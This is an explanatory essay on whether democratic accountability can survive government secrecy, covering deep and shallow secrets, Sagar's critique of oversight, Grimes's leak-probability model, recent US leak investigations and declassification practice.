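# Whether Democratic Accountability Survives Government Secrecy: Leaks, Elections and Later Review

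## The argument that secret government can still be held to account

Democratic accountability means that people who hold public power answer to citizens for how they use it. Voters can remove officials, legislatures can question them and courts can try them. State secrecy means that a government deliberately withholds information from the public, usually on grounds of national security. Democracies, like autocracies, run spies, develop weapons, plan military operations and intercept communications without telling their citizens, and most citizens accept that some of this has to stay hidden. This secrecy conflicts with accountability because citizens cannot judge what they do not know about.

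A common defence of secret programs (policies or operations whose existence or content a government deliberately conceals) is that the conflict is only temporary. An insider talks, a journalist publishes, an opposition party wins office and opens the files, or an inquiry takes evidence years later. An autocrat has much less of this to fear. The defence matters most where a secret program creates a power that is hard to take back, as an AI system able to overpower its owner's rivals would be. Stated in full, it is a chain of five steps:

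1. The public learns the main facts of the program, by whatever route (exposure).
2. Someone establishes which officials ordered the program, approved it or knew of it.
3. Voters, legislators, judges or prosecutors react.
4. The government changes or ends the policy (correction).
5. The officials responsible pay a cost, such as loss of office, prosecution or lasting disgrace (sanction), and this deters their successors.

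A government may complete only some of the later steps. It may end a program and punish nobody, or dismiss a minister and continue the program. Even if each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, given the success of the one before it, the whole sequence would finish in only about one case in three. The program may also go on doing harm between its start and its exposure (the exposure lag), and between its exposure and a change of policy (the response lag). Deterrence may make accountability work better than this arithmetic suggests, because an official who expects exposure may never start the program. But the official may instead start it and take more care to leave no records.

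Defenders of secret government often fail to distinguish three claims: that secret abuses are exposed, that exposure leads to correction, and that democracies do both better than autocracies. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A famous leak proves that a secret came out, but the policy may have continued anyway. A democracy may expose and correct abuses better than every autocracy and still do so too rarely or too slowly to address the harm in question.

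### Classification and the depth of a secret

Classification is the formal system by which officials decide what is secret. They mark a document with a level, such as "secret" or "top secret", and only people with the matching clearance may read it. In the United States, the president largely sets the rules. Harry Truman signed an order in September 1951 that set minimum standards for handling classified information across the executive branch; his successor replaced it in 1953, and many versions have followed, as Jason Manosevitz recounts in *Secrets and Leaks*. Executive agencies reported a then-record 23.4 million classification actions in fiscal year 2008, according to the legal scholar David Pozen in *Deep Secrecy* (2010).

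Pozen is mainly interested in the difference between shallow and deep secrets, which such totals don't show. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is keeping it from them. They may know, for example, that an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse, but not what the photographs show. A secret is deep if outsiders don't suspect that there is anything to find. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her can ask what happened there or decide not to bother, but she can do neither if she has no idea that the meeting took place.

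Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree. Depth depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they know it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep, partly because they share a training and an outlook. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers hear that some such plot exists, the secret becomes shallower even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot. Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public heard of it immediately after the killing, since by then nobody could influence the decision.

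Pozen admits that the scheme is awkward because the depth of a secret depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War everyone assumed that the US government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic one. He offers no general rule for choosing a description, and asks only whether the public had meaningful notice. That question is still useful for the chain of accountability, because most of the ordinary tools of exposure need somebody to go looking. For example, the US Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010), a blog post by people who file such requests, points out that it is difficult to ask for information one does not know exists.

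A shallow secret can still be harmful. Citizens may know that their government is withholding something and still be unable to find out what it is. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal conduct.

### The case for secrecy now and accountability later

The oldest version of the defence comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer. He relied on what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, meaning the public in its role as judge of officials, with publicity as its source of evidence. He allowed that publicity could do harm for a time, but reasoned that in each case disclosure eventually can no longer do that harm, whereas "at no time can the good produced by publicity cease". On this reasoning, the good of disclosure must eventually outweigh the harm. The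 political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), calls this approach retrospection, which means holding officials to account in public once the need for secrecy has passed. The approach is weak in defence and foreign relations, where most secret programs sit, because, as Bentham conceded, the nature of the business makes it hardly possible to set a limit in advance on how long secrecy may be needed.

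Reviewing secret acts afterwards does not settle what citizens should know in the meantime. One answer comes from Immanuel Kant, who held in 1795 that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the general principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that this test applies to the principle, not the particular act, so some acts can still be kept secret. Police cannot announce the date of a surprise raid on a mafia, but nobody would call the raid unjust for that reason. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay "comparatively secret".

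The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson turned the Kantian idea into a working rule in 1996. Under their test, a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details after officials have carried it out. In Sagar's illustration, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, but not for the location of each one. In Pozen's terms, the test permits shallow secrets but not deep ones. Gutmann and Thompson's own example of a deep secret is the radiation experiments that the US government conducted on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans had approved the war without any notice that it might involve such experiments.

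Michael Colaresi, another political scientist, makes the case on practical grounds in his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He accepts that democracies need secrecy in foreign policy and that leaders can abuse it. His remedy is strong oversight by bodies that do not depend on the president or prime minister for their power. He argues that leaders who expect such a body to examine the record later have a reason to behave now, and he reports statistical evidence that democracies with this kind of oversight do better in international crises. He also notes that American presidents have suffered politically when abuses came out. Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, and Ronald Reagan lost popularity and legislative influence over the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials secretly sold arms to Iran and funded Nicaraguan rebels.

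The political scientist Tobias Gibson admired Colaresi's book but disputed part of its remedy in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014). He argued that adding overseers may reduce oversight, because the work is costly and each body would prefer that another do it. He also thought that Congress should examine executive actions as they happen rather than afterwards. Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, notes that the expert committees on which Colaresi's argument rests rarely look at foreign policy and mostly deal with surveillance of the state's own citizens. Their existence is therefore weak evidence that anyone is reviewing covert operations abroad.

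Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, gave the most optimistic reading of the American record in *Power and Constraint* (2012). The presidency grew more powerful after the attacks of September 2001, but in his account it also acquired an unusual number of watchers: judges, congressional committees, inspectors general, lawyers inside the agencies, reporters, and campaign groups that sued for documents. He argued that their combined pressure forced changes to several of Bush's counterterrorism policies, and that these changes help to explain why Barack Obama could keep so many of them. No single watcher has to be reliable in the network Goldsmith describes, which is a strength of his account provided that the watchers do not all depend on the same source of information.

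### Sagar's objection

Sagar argues that secrecy undermines democratic accountability to a large extent. He begins with the three ordinary ways in which citizens control a government: elections, public opinion and public deliberation. Elections require that voters and the incumbent's rivals know enough to judge performance. Public opinion is a check only if people can form views independently of the officials they are judging. On foreign affairs they often may not, since Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied half a century of American polling and concluded that administrations had led public opinion more than they followed it. Public deliberation needs shared facts, and an official can defeat it by citing evidence that nobody else may see. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales did this when he said that warrantless surveillance had helped to prevent terrorist attacks but that he could not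 publicly give examples.

Sagar thinks citizens cannot simply disbelieve such claims, at least as a general policy. They authorized secrecy because they accepted that some information has to stay hidden, so it would be inconsistent to ignore information merely because it is hidden. A democracy therefore needs some way either to give citizens the evidence or to assure them that officials are withholding it fairly, and Sagar considers three possibilities.

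Transparency rules, such as freedom-of-information laws, let governments withhold only information whose release would do harm. Nobody can estimate that harm in public without revealing the secret, so the task falls to the executive. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to supply the evidence. He thinks Gutmann and Thompson's test fails for the same reason, because even explaining why a secret exists can give it away, and the executive decides when it would. For decades, he notes, US governments refused to publish even the total intelligence budget.

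The hardest case for their test is the reply that an agency can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends such replies if the rule permitting them and the legitimate grounds for secrecy are public, and if procedural checks are in place. This fairly answers the charge that the practice is undemocratic in principle, but it shifts the burden of holding agencies to account onto whoever carries out those checks.

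The overseer of secret government is usually a legislature or a court, acting for citizens behind closed doors. Sagar calls this mediation, and his practical objection is that overseers see what the executive chooses to show them. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the press. "What do I know?" one of them, Ron Wyden, reportedly said. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." American judges can review classification decisions afresh in freedom-of-information cases, but a 1992 survey by Robert Deyling, which Sagar cites, found that they had upheld the government in nearly every case.

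Better access might fix these faults, and some countries, including Germany and Norway, give overseers more of it. But it would not answer Sagar's deeper objection, which is that secret oversight moves the risk of abuse to a different set of insiders. Members of a secret committee, unlike ordinary legislators, cannot tell the public about wrongdoing they find. If the president's party controls the committee, it may cover up for him, and if his opponents control it, they may use what they learn for partisan ends. Citizens cannot tell which is happening.

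Retrospection seems to avoid this problem because it takes place in the open, but in practice the executive controls declassification. Someone has to decide case by case because, as Bentham conceded, nobody can say in advance when a secret will become harmless. Rotation in office helps less than Bentham hoped, since a new government may release or withhold its predecessor's papers to suit itself. Sagar's example is an order by George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past ones, issued shortly before the release of Reagan-era records likely to touch on Bush's father and members of his own administration. Sagar grants that retrospection has sometimes worked, as in the Iran-Contra investigation and Britain's Scott Inquiry into arms exports to Iraq, but only where public controversy had forced the executive to cooperate. A defender can reply that citizens don't need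 documents to notice a disaster and punish those in charge. Sagar answers with Tocqueville's warning that democracies may learn from their errors too late.

The remaining check is leaking, which Sagar calls circumvention because it goes around the executive's authority. He observes that the debates over warrantless surveillance, secret renditions and interrogation at Guantanamo Bay all began with newspaper reports, though they seemed to show that oversight was healthy. His 2013 book adds that such disclosures prompt Congress and the courts to act, according to Manosevitz's review in the CIA's journal. Sagar does not find this reassuring. Leakers break the law, so an executive can suppress them. They are also unelected, and their anonymity prevents readers from checking their motives or facts. A constitution can hardly authorize one official to reveal what it authorizes another to conceal,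 so the check on public power depends on the conscience of private individuals.

The objection is mainly that citizens have no good reason to trust overseers whose work they cannot see. This does not show that the overseers fail, and Sagar himself allows that mediation may sometimes succeed without anyone outside knowing. His list of leaked programs is also short, comes from a few years in one country, and could not include whatever is still secret. The objection is strongest against the first step of the chain. It gives little reason to doubt that legislatures, courts and inquiries can trace responsibility and compel change once they know where to look. Goldsmith's many watchers are also an impressive force, but only under the same condition.

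A leak needs an insider who knows of the program and objects to it. In Pozen's account, a deep secret is held by a small group of officials with similar training and loyalties. Such a secret has few potential leakers, and they are the people least likely to object. Leaks, which democracies depend on most to expose secret programs, are therefore probably least effective for the programs that outsiders have no other way of discovering.

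## How secrets leak, and how soon

The number of people who know a secret should affect how long it lasts, and a short formula makes this exact. Suppose that N people know of a secret program and that each has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in any given year, whatever the others do. Between them they produce leaks at an average rate of N × p a year. If the leaks come at random at that steady rate, the chance that nobody has leaked after t years is exp(−Npt), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The chance that the secret is out by then is

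L = 1 − exp(−Npt)

If a program has 1,000 insiders who each have a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a year, Np is 0.1, and the chance of exposure is about 10% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten. It reaches 50% when Npt equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which here takes just under seven years. With twice as many insiders, it would take half as long.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

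The physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), estimated p from three American scandals to show that a conspiracy large enough to fake a moon landing could not stay secret for long. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program for collecting internet communications, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew that it worked. The third was the FBI forensic laboratory's use of misleading methods, which its employee Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998.

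| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Grimes's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

An agency of 30,000 people kept PRISM secret for six years, which makes 180,000 person-years. Grimes assumed that a secret's chance of having leaked was at least one half by the time it did leak. For a chance of one half, Npt must equal 0.69, so p is 0.69 divided by 180,000, or a little under 3.9 in a million. Grimes gets 4.09 in a million because his formula differs slightly from this simpler one.

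Grimes's highest estimate of p is 60 times his lowest. A program with 1,000 insiders would reach even odds of exposure after about 170 years at the lowest value, but in less than three years at the highest. Grimes chose the lowest, to give conspirators every advantage, and still concluded that large conspiracies fail. He calculated that no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a risk of exposure below 5%, and that 125 could keep one for a century at the same risk. This is a good argument against a faked moon landing, but a covert government program may need fewer than 125 people, so leaks may not expose it.

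### Errors in the formula

Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year, where the simple model uses Np, the average number of leaks a year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare. But because a chance cannot exceed one, Grimes's formula limits the probability of exposure within a year to 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, even if every person on Earth knows the secret. It also means that reaching 95% takes at least three years. Several of his best-known results are just above that minimum: 3.17 years for a suppressed cancer cure that 714,000 people would know about, and 3.68 years for a moon hoax involving 411,000. With the same p, the simple model gives about one year for the cancer cure and under two for the moon hoax. The mistake therefore makes secrets shared by very many people look too safe, but hardly affects results for groups of the size that runs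 a covert operation.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) deals with a different fault, in how he treated groups that change size. He had multiplied the latest yearly rate by the whole time elapsed, as though the group had always been as small as it was at the end. As the conspirators died off, the chance that the secret had come out appeared to fall, which is impossible. The corrected version adds up the rate over every moment from the start:

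L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

where φ(s) is the rate of leaks at time s. When leaks are rare, the integral is close to p multiplied by the total number of person-years for which people have known the secret. This has an odd consequence for one-off events. If 100 people take part in one and live for another 40 years on average, they accumulate 4,000 person-years between them and then no more. The chance that any of them ever leaks is under 2% at Grimes's lowest p and about 62% at his highest. A secret can outlive everyone who could have told it.

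### The secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objects that nobody knows how many comparable secrets have stayed hidden, so nobody can say what share of them fail. A hypothetical example shows how badly studying only exposed secrets can mislead. Suppose a government starts 100 leaky programs, which average 0.1 leaks a year each, and 100 tight ones, which average 0.005. After 25 years, about 92 of the leaky programs and 12 of the tight ones would have come out. A historian who studied the exposed programs would find that nearly nine in ten were leaky, and might reasonably infer that secrets seldom last, even though about 88 of the tight programs would still be secret.

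Grimes accepted that relying on exposed cases might push his estimate of p too high, but thought that his generous head counts more than made up for it. They may have, but nobody knows the size of either error, so nobody can check. A proper estimate would start from a full list of the secret programs begun in some period, including those still hidden, and only governments have such lists. Three cases would be too few even without the bias. If exposures happen at random, a single wait of six years is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a leak rate anywhere from about a thirteenth of Grimes's figure to four times it.

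The head counts are also flawed. Grimes used the entire NSA staff for PRISM, the present officer corps of the Public Health Service for Tuskegee, and a modern figure of 500 forensic staff for the FBI, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of that scandal. Dividing by 28 instead of 500 would raise the FBI estimate to about four in a thousand, or 1,000 times the estimate for PRISM.

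It isn't obvious whom to count. Hagen takes up a point made by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three men who exposed these programs had conspired in them. Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, the Public Health Service employee who told the press about Tuskegee, each came across something at work and objected to it. Hagen still thinks it fair to call them insiders. But then the relevant N is the number of people well placed to find out, which may be far larger than the number of conspirators and far smaller than the number of employees, and he doubts that anyone can measure it.

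Tuskegee fits the model worst, because its doctors published their results in medical journals. They deceived the patients, but any physician could have read about the study. It took 25 years for someone to make the public take notice, and others had raised ethical questions before Buxtun did. Hagen draws the wider lesson that a leak or confession may change nothing. His examples include Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed with him, but the government dismissed the story and the press mostly ignored it. Hagen does not claim that Jowers told the truth. L is the chance that somebody talks, but exposure also requires that the public have reason to believe that person. Documents help a great deal with that, so insiders who can copy files matter more than insiders who merely know the secret.

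### Compartments

Governments try to limit what each insider knows by dividing a program into compartments and telling people only what their own task requires. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners split up operations so that no single leak would reveal much. Dentith points out that NSA employees who processed data need not have known that the agency had collected it unlawfully. Hagen guesses that a faked moon landing might have required only a few hundred people to know the truth, about a thousandth of the number that Grimes assumed.

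Compartments do reduce N, but if N is reduced in the forecast, it must also be reduced in the cases used to estimate p. If only 300 people at the NSA had understood PRISM, its exposure after six years would imply a p of about 385 in a million, not four in a million. A moon hoax known to 300 people would then also reach even odds of exposure in six years. Hagen's objection therefore makes Grimes's estimate much less precise, but it doesn't show that small groups keep secrets well. That would require evidence that p itself is lower in small groups. There are reasons to expect this, because their leaders can pick members for discretion, watch them closely and guess at once who talked.

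A compartment works only if people outside it cannot read what is inside. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, the authorities allege that he repeatedly opened intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his work and passed information from them to a reporter. If that is true, the N for those reports was the number of people whose accounts could open them. An agency that wants to keep a program deeply hidden therefore has to give up some sharing among analysts, because wider access raises N.

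### Who leaks, and why officials put up with it

Whole programs are rarely exposed, but ordinary leaks are common. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013) collects what evidence there is for the United States. In a mid-1980s survey by Harvard's Kennedy School, 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak information to the press. Only half of the officials replied, and the question was not limited to classified information. A Senate Intelligence Committee study counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first six months of 1986.

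Very little of this leaking is whistleblowing. Stephen Hess, whose 1984 classification Pozen follows, sorted leaks by motive. Officials leak to feel important, to win favour with a reporter, to promote or sink a policy, to hurt a rival or to see how the public will react to an idea. Some leak to reveal what they think is an abuse, the only motive Hess associated mainly with career staff. Pozen finds that political appointees and others near the top do most of the leaking, since they know reporters and can gain from the coverage, while junior officials risk their careers. But senior officials are also the most likely to have approved a secret program, so few leaks may expose wrongdoing even when leaks are common.

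Several observers whom Pozen cites thought that more and more mid-level employees went to the press as the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations pursued controversial policies. If insiders leak more readily when they think a policy is wrong, then p rises with the seriousness of the abuse, and a model with a fixed p understates how well leaks serve accountability. How much p rises is unknown, and a government can hold it down by recruiting people who approve of the policy.

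Pozen mainly asks why so few leakers are punished. In the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, the federal government brought roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media, most of them under Barack Obama. According to Pozen, the government hardly tries to punish leakers. Agencies report only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, which has been slow to subpoena reporters. He therefore thinks the usual explanation, that investigators struggle to identify leakers and that a trial would reveal more secrets, is at best part of the answer.

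Pozen argues that enforcement against leakers is lax because this benefits senior officials, who often want to get classified information into the press without taking responsibility for it. A "plant" is a disclosure that the leadership has authorized, and Pozen coined "pleak" for the many disclosures whose authorization is partial or unclear. Both are useful to officials because readers cannot be sure where the information came from. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that any unpunished disclosure was a plant. Unnamed officials described the American drone campaign in this way, shaping opinion about it while the government avoided the risks of acknowledging it. Tolerating leaks also reassures Congress and the press that a president cannot hide everything.

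Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan*, replies that this explains plants much better than it explains real leaks. Presidents may have the right to disclose what they like, in which case a plant breaks no law and it is no surprise that it goes unpunished. Plants also don't need much camouflage, since an experienced observer can usually guess the source by asking who gains. And Sagar cannot see what the executive gains by tolerating leaks that damage it, such as disclosures of how the NSA collects intelligence. Pozen concedes that the informal penalties that restrain senior leakers, such as loss of standing among colleagues, have little effect on the junior officials who typically make such disclosures.

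Sagar thinks the government would stop more leaks if it could. Routine subpoenas would drive leakers to publishers abroad, and Snowden gave this as his reason for going to the *Guardian*. Lie detectors are unreliable. News organizations and civil-liberties groups attack any attempt at enforcement, and a public that distrusts secrecy tends to side with them. Sagar compares the Justice Department to a guard dog whose owner kicks it whenever it bites. Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, said he did not want leak prosecutions to be his legacy.

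The evidence from 2013 suggests that Pozen better explains why senior officials go unpunished for leaking, and Sagar better explains why junior officials do. If Pozen is right, a government could stop many more leaks if it no longer cared about planting information in the press itself. On Sagar's account, it would also have to stop caring about the press or find a way around it.

### What leakers risk, and what newspapers hold back

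The Espionage Act makes it a crime to gather, receive or pass on national defence information without authority. Federal whistleblower laws protect employees who take a complaint to designated officials or congressional committees, but not those who go directly to the press. They also do not stop an agency from revoking an employee's security clearance, which usually ends a career in the field. Pozen quotes the legal scholar Stephen Vladeck, who reads these laws as giving "absolutely zero protection" to someone who publishes classified information, even if it reveals illegal government conduct. Other democracies have also treated leakers harshly, as Israel did Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed its nuclear program.

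Publishers face much less legal risk than their sources. The Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The controlling opinion required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Pozen reads later decisions as setting a standard nearly as high for prosecuting a journalist after publication, though no such case had gone far enough to settle it when he wrote. But the Court has declined to recognize any right of reporters to protect their sources, and Congress had passed no federal shield law to create one. Roughly two dozen American journalists had gone to jail over several decades, most of them briefly, for refusing to name a source.

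Editors also choose to hold things back. Pozen writes that in many instances news organizations have delayed a story or left out details after officials warned them of the danger. This lengthens the exposure lag in a way that Grimes's model ignores, because the public still doesn't know the secret after it has leaked. Competition pushes editors to publish sooner, since one who waits may lose the story to a rival. In May 2012 the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot although the White House had asked it not to. The Justice Department then subpoenaed the AP's phone records, and the newspaper industry protested. Sagar, who thinks the story exposed no wrongdoing, could find few cases in which a news organization had faced any real consequences for reckless publication.

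Hagen mentions the possibility, raised by the philosopher Lee Basham, that editors suppress some stories altogether because they are too damaging to the institutions the press depends on. Hagen calls Basham's case "far from decisive", and it would be hard to make it decisive, because the public learns that an editor delayed a story only if the story eventually runs. The sample therefore again leaves out the cases that matter most, the stories that never ran.

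### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has begun using several of the tools that Pozen found unused. On 31 October 2025 the *Washington Post* published an article containing classified information from an intelligence report. Ten weeks later the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor, whom prosecutors accuse of taking printouts home and passing them to the *Post* reporter Hannah Natanson. On 14 January 2026 agents searched Natanson's house and took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a watch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026).

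William Porter, the magistrate judge who had approved the warrant, ruled in February that he would examine the devices himself instead of letting the Justice Department do it. He ordered the government to return everything outside the scope of the warrant, but refused to return the devices immediately. He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 when they asked for the warrant, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*. With few exceptions, the act bars the government from seizing journalists' unpublished work. Natanson was not a target of the investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter's electronic devices*.

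Prosecutors asked another judge to intervene but had no answer by early May, when a court released Perez-Lugones into home confinement over their objections. He has pleaded not guilty to five counts of transmitting national defence information and one of retaining it. Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026) gives his trial date as 22 February, presumably in 2027. A prosecutor stressed that the material concerned current military movements in the Caribbean and around Venezuela. Leaks of that kind can reach the public while a policy is still under way.

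The administration has also sought reporters' testimony and records. In June 2026 it withdrew grand jury subpoenas to journalists at the *Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, could not establish why. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said of leak investigations that "reporters are not our targets" and that officials entrusted with secrets must keep them.

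The Justice Department has not backed down in another investigation. In September 2025 the *New York Times* published an account by Dave Philipps and the freelance reporter Matthew Cole of a failed Navy SEAL mission near the North Korean coast, in which several unarmed North Koreans died. The mission took place in 2019, about six years before the public heard of it. The department then sought Cole's phone records from AT&T and, in February 2026, demanded his testimony and two years of notes. His lawyers have asked a court to void that demand. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation* reports that they learned of the request to AT&T only in November 2026, a year after the government made it. A *Times* spokesman accused the department of breaking its own guidelines. The public does not know whether AT&T handed anything over.

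The department also obtained an order for the LinkedIn data of Cole and four other *Times* journalists. A federal appeals court is considering what appears to be the same dispute, in which LinkedIn is resisting an order for details of about 1,900 interactions by six users. The company accepts that the government can have some records but calls the demand too broad. At the hearing, Judge Harvie Wilkinson told the government that reporters have "a basic interest" in keeping their sources confidential, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goons Busted Trying to Secretly Spy On LinkedIn DMs*.

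Prosecutors have also pursued a former senior official, though not over a leak to the press. In December 2026 a judge sentenced John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser and later a fierce critic, to six months for sending classified information to relatives. Prosecutors had wanted five years, according to Independent en Español's *John Bolton, exasesor de seguridad nacional de Trump, es sentenciado*. The judge cited his age and long public service as reasons for a shorter term, and these considerations would do little for a young contractor.

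These cases partly support both sides of the argument about enforcement. The arrest of Perez-Lugones within ten weeks suggests that the government can find some leakers quickly when it wants to, which favours Pozen. But judges have limited what the government can do with a reporter's files, an obstacle of the kind Sagar described, and some leakers stay hidden. After someone gave Politico a draft Supreme Court opinion on abortion in 2022, investigators interviewed 97 employees and did not identify the leaker. TheWrap's *DOJ Intensifies Criminal Probe Into Supreme Court's Politico Leak* reports that prosecutors have since issued grand jury subpoenas in that case too.

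The effect on p is harder to see, because leaks that never happen leave no court record. The *Post* warned that the search of Natanson's home had endangered her communications with more than 1,000 sources, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones. If some of them never speak to a reporter again, and others who were considering it decide not to start, as may happen, secrets will last longer.

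## Disclosure by rule: declassification and freedom-of-information requests

Most democracies give citizens sources besides leaks by requiring officials to open old records after a set number of years and to answer requests for particular records. In the United States, Barack Obama set the rules on classification in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. Any president can replace such an order without asking Congress.

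### From classification to the open shelf

Before a CIA officer can classify a report on a covert operation, one of a fairly small group of officials must have decided that information of this kind needs protection, and at what level. Agencies counted 1,661 such officials in fiscal year 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that inspects how agencies classify. Everyone else with a clearance copies the marking from an existing document or a written guide, which is called derivative classification. In fiscal year 2016, agencies made 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones (infoDOCKET, 2017), so one over-cautious original decision can spread to many documents.

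The officer also marks the report with a release date, usually no more than 25 years away. Obama's order adds that no information may stay classified indefinitely, a principle the Federation of American Scientists welcomed. A record of permanent historical value that has not been released sooner should be declassified automatically when it is 25 years old, a rule that dates from Bill Clinton's 1995 order. Clinton allowed three grounds for further delay, and George W. Bush's 2003 order added four more (David 2013).

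In practice little of this is automatic. An agency can get approval to keep a record classified longer if release would, for example, identify a human source or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, so reviewers read the files before the deadline. If a page contains another agency's information, they send it to that agency for review too. Exempted records come due again at 50 years and, in rarer cases, at 75. In fiscal year 2016 agencies reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43%.

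These repeated reviews had left the National Archives with about 400 million pages older than 25 years that the public could not read. Obama's order set up a National Declassification Center to clear them by the end of 2013. The center's director told Federal News Network that its new process took records off a "review and re-review merry-go-round", although many agencies had not screened their records for nuclear secrets as the law required. By 2015 the center had reviewed 352 million pages, but Unredacted (2015) pointed out that 222 million of them had not yet been through the Archives' own processing, which declassified pages must also complete before the public can read them.

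The whole classification system cost over $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017, according to an official estimate reported by infoDOCKET (2018). More recent figures are unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security-clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether spending or bookkeeping had changed. The Office also counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification. If agencies still classify at the 2016 rate, each would have to handle about 40,000 new classification actions a year to keep up.

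### How much should not be secret

Most estimates of over-classification are guesses by people who have read many classified documents. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that about half of classified information might not need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 2001, put the share at three-quarters of what he had read. Such guesses are hard to check because, as Sagar observes, the number of secrets a government keeps does not show how many it needs. Official inspections don't settle the question either. Inspectors found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the contents needed protection.

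The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials, provides better evidence. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document and, if the agency refuses twice, may appeal to the panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven. In nearly four cases out of five, then, the panel released material the agency had withheld. This does not mean that four-fifths of all secrets are needless, because people presumably appeal where they expect to win, and a secret that was worth keeping in 1961 may be harmless now.

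The panel is also slow. Those 33 documents came from 14 appeals, and about 1,200 more appeals were waiting, which would take 86 years at that rate. One of the 14, on American involvement in Laos in 1961, has a case number from 2014. New procedures from August 2026 should help somewhat. More than half of the waiting appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel will now look for rulings that settle many cases together, and it may send undecided requests back to the agencies. That would shorten the panel's list, but requesters will benefit only if the agencies answer the second time.

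### Releases on a president's order

A president who wants records released can make it happen much faster. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the release of the remaining files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King. Agencies published more than 400,000 pages in under five months, according to Casepoint, which sells document-review software. In July 2026 Trump said his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who feared for cyber operations, foreign relationships and lives.

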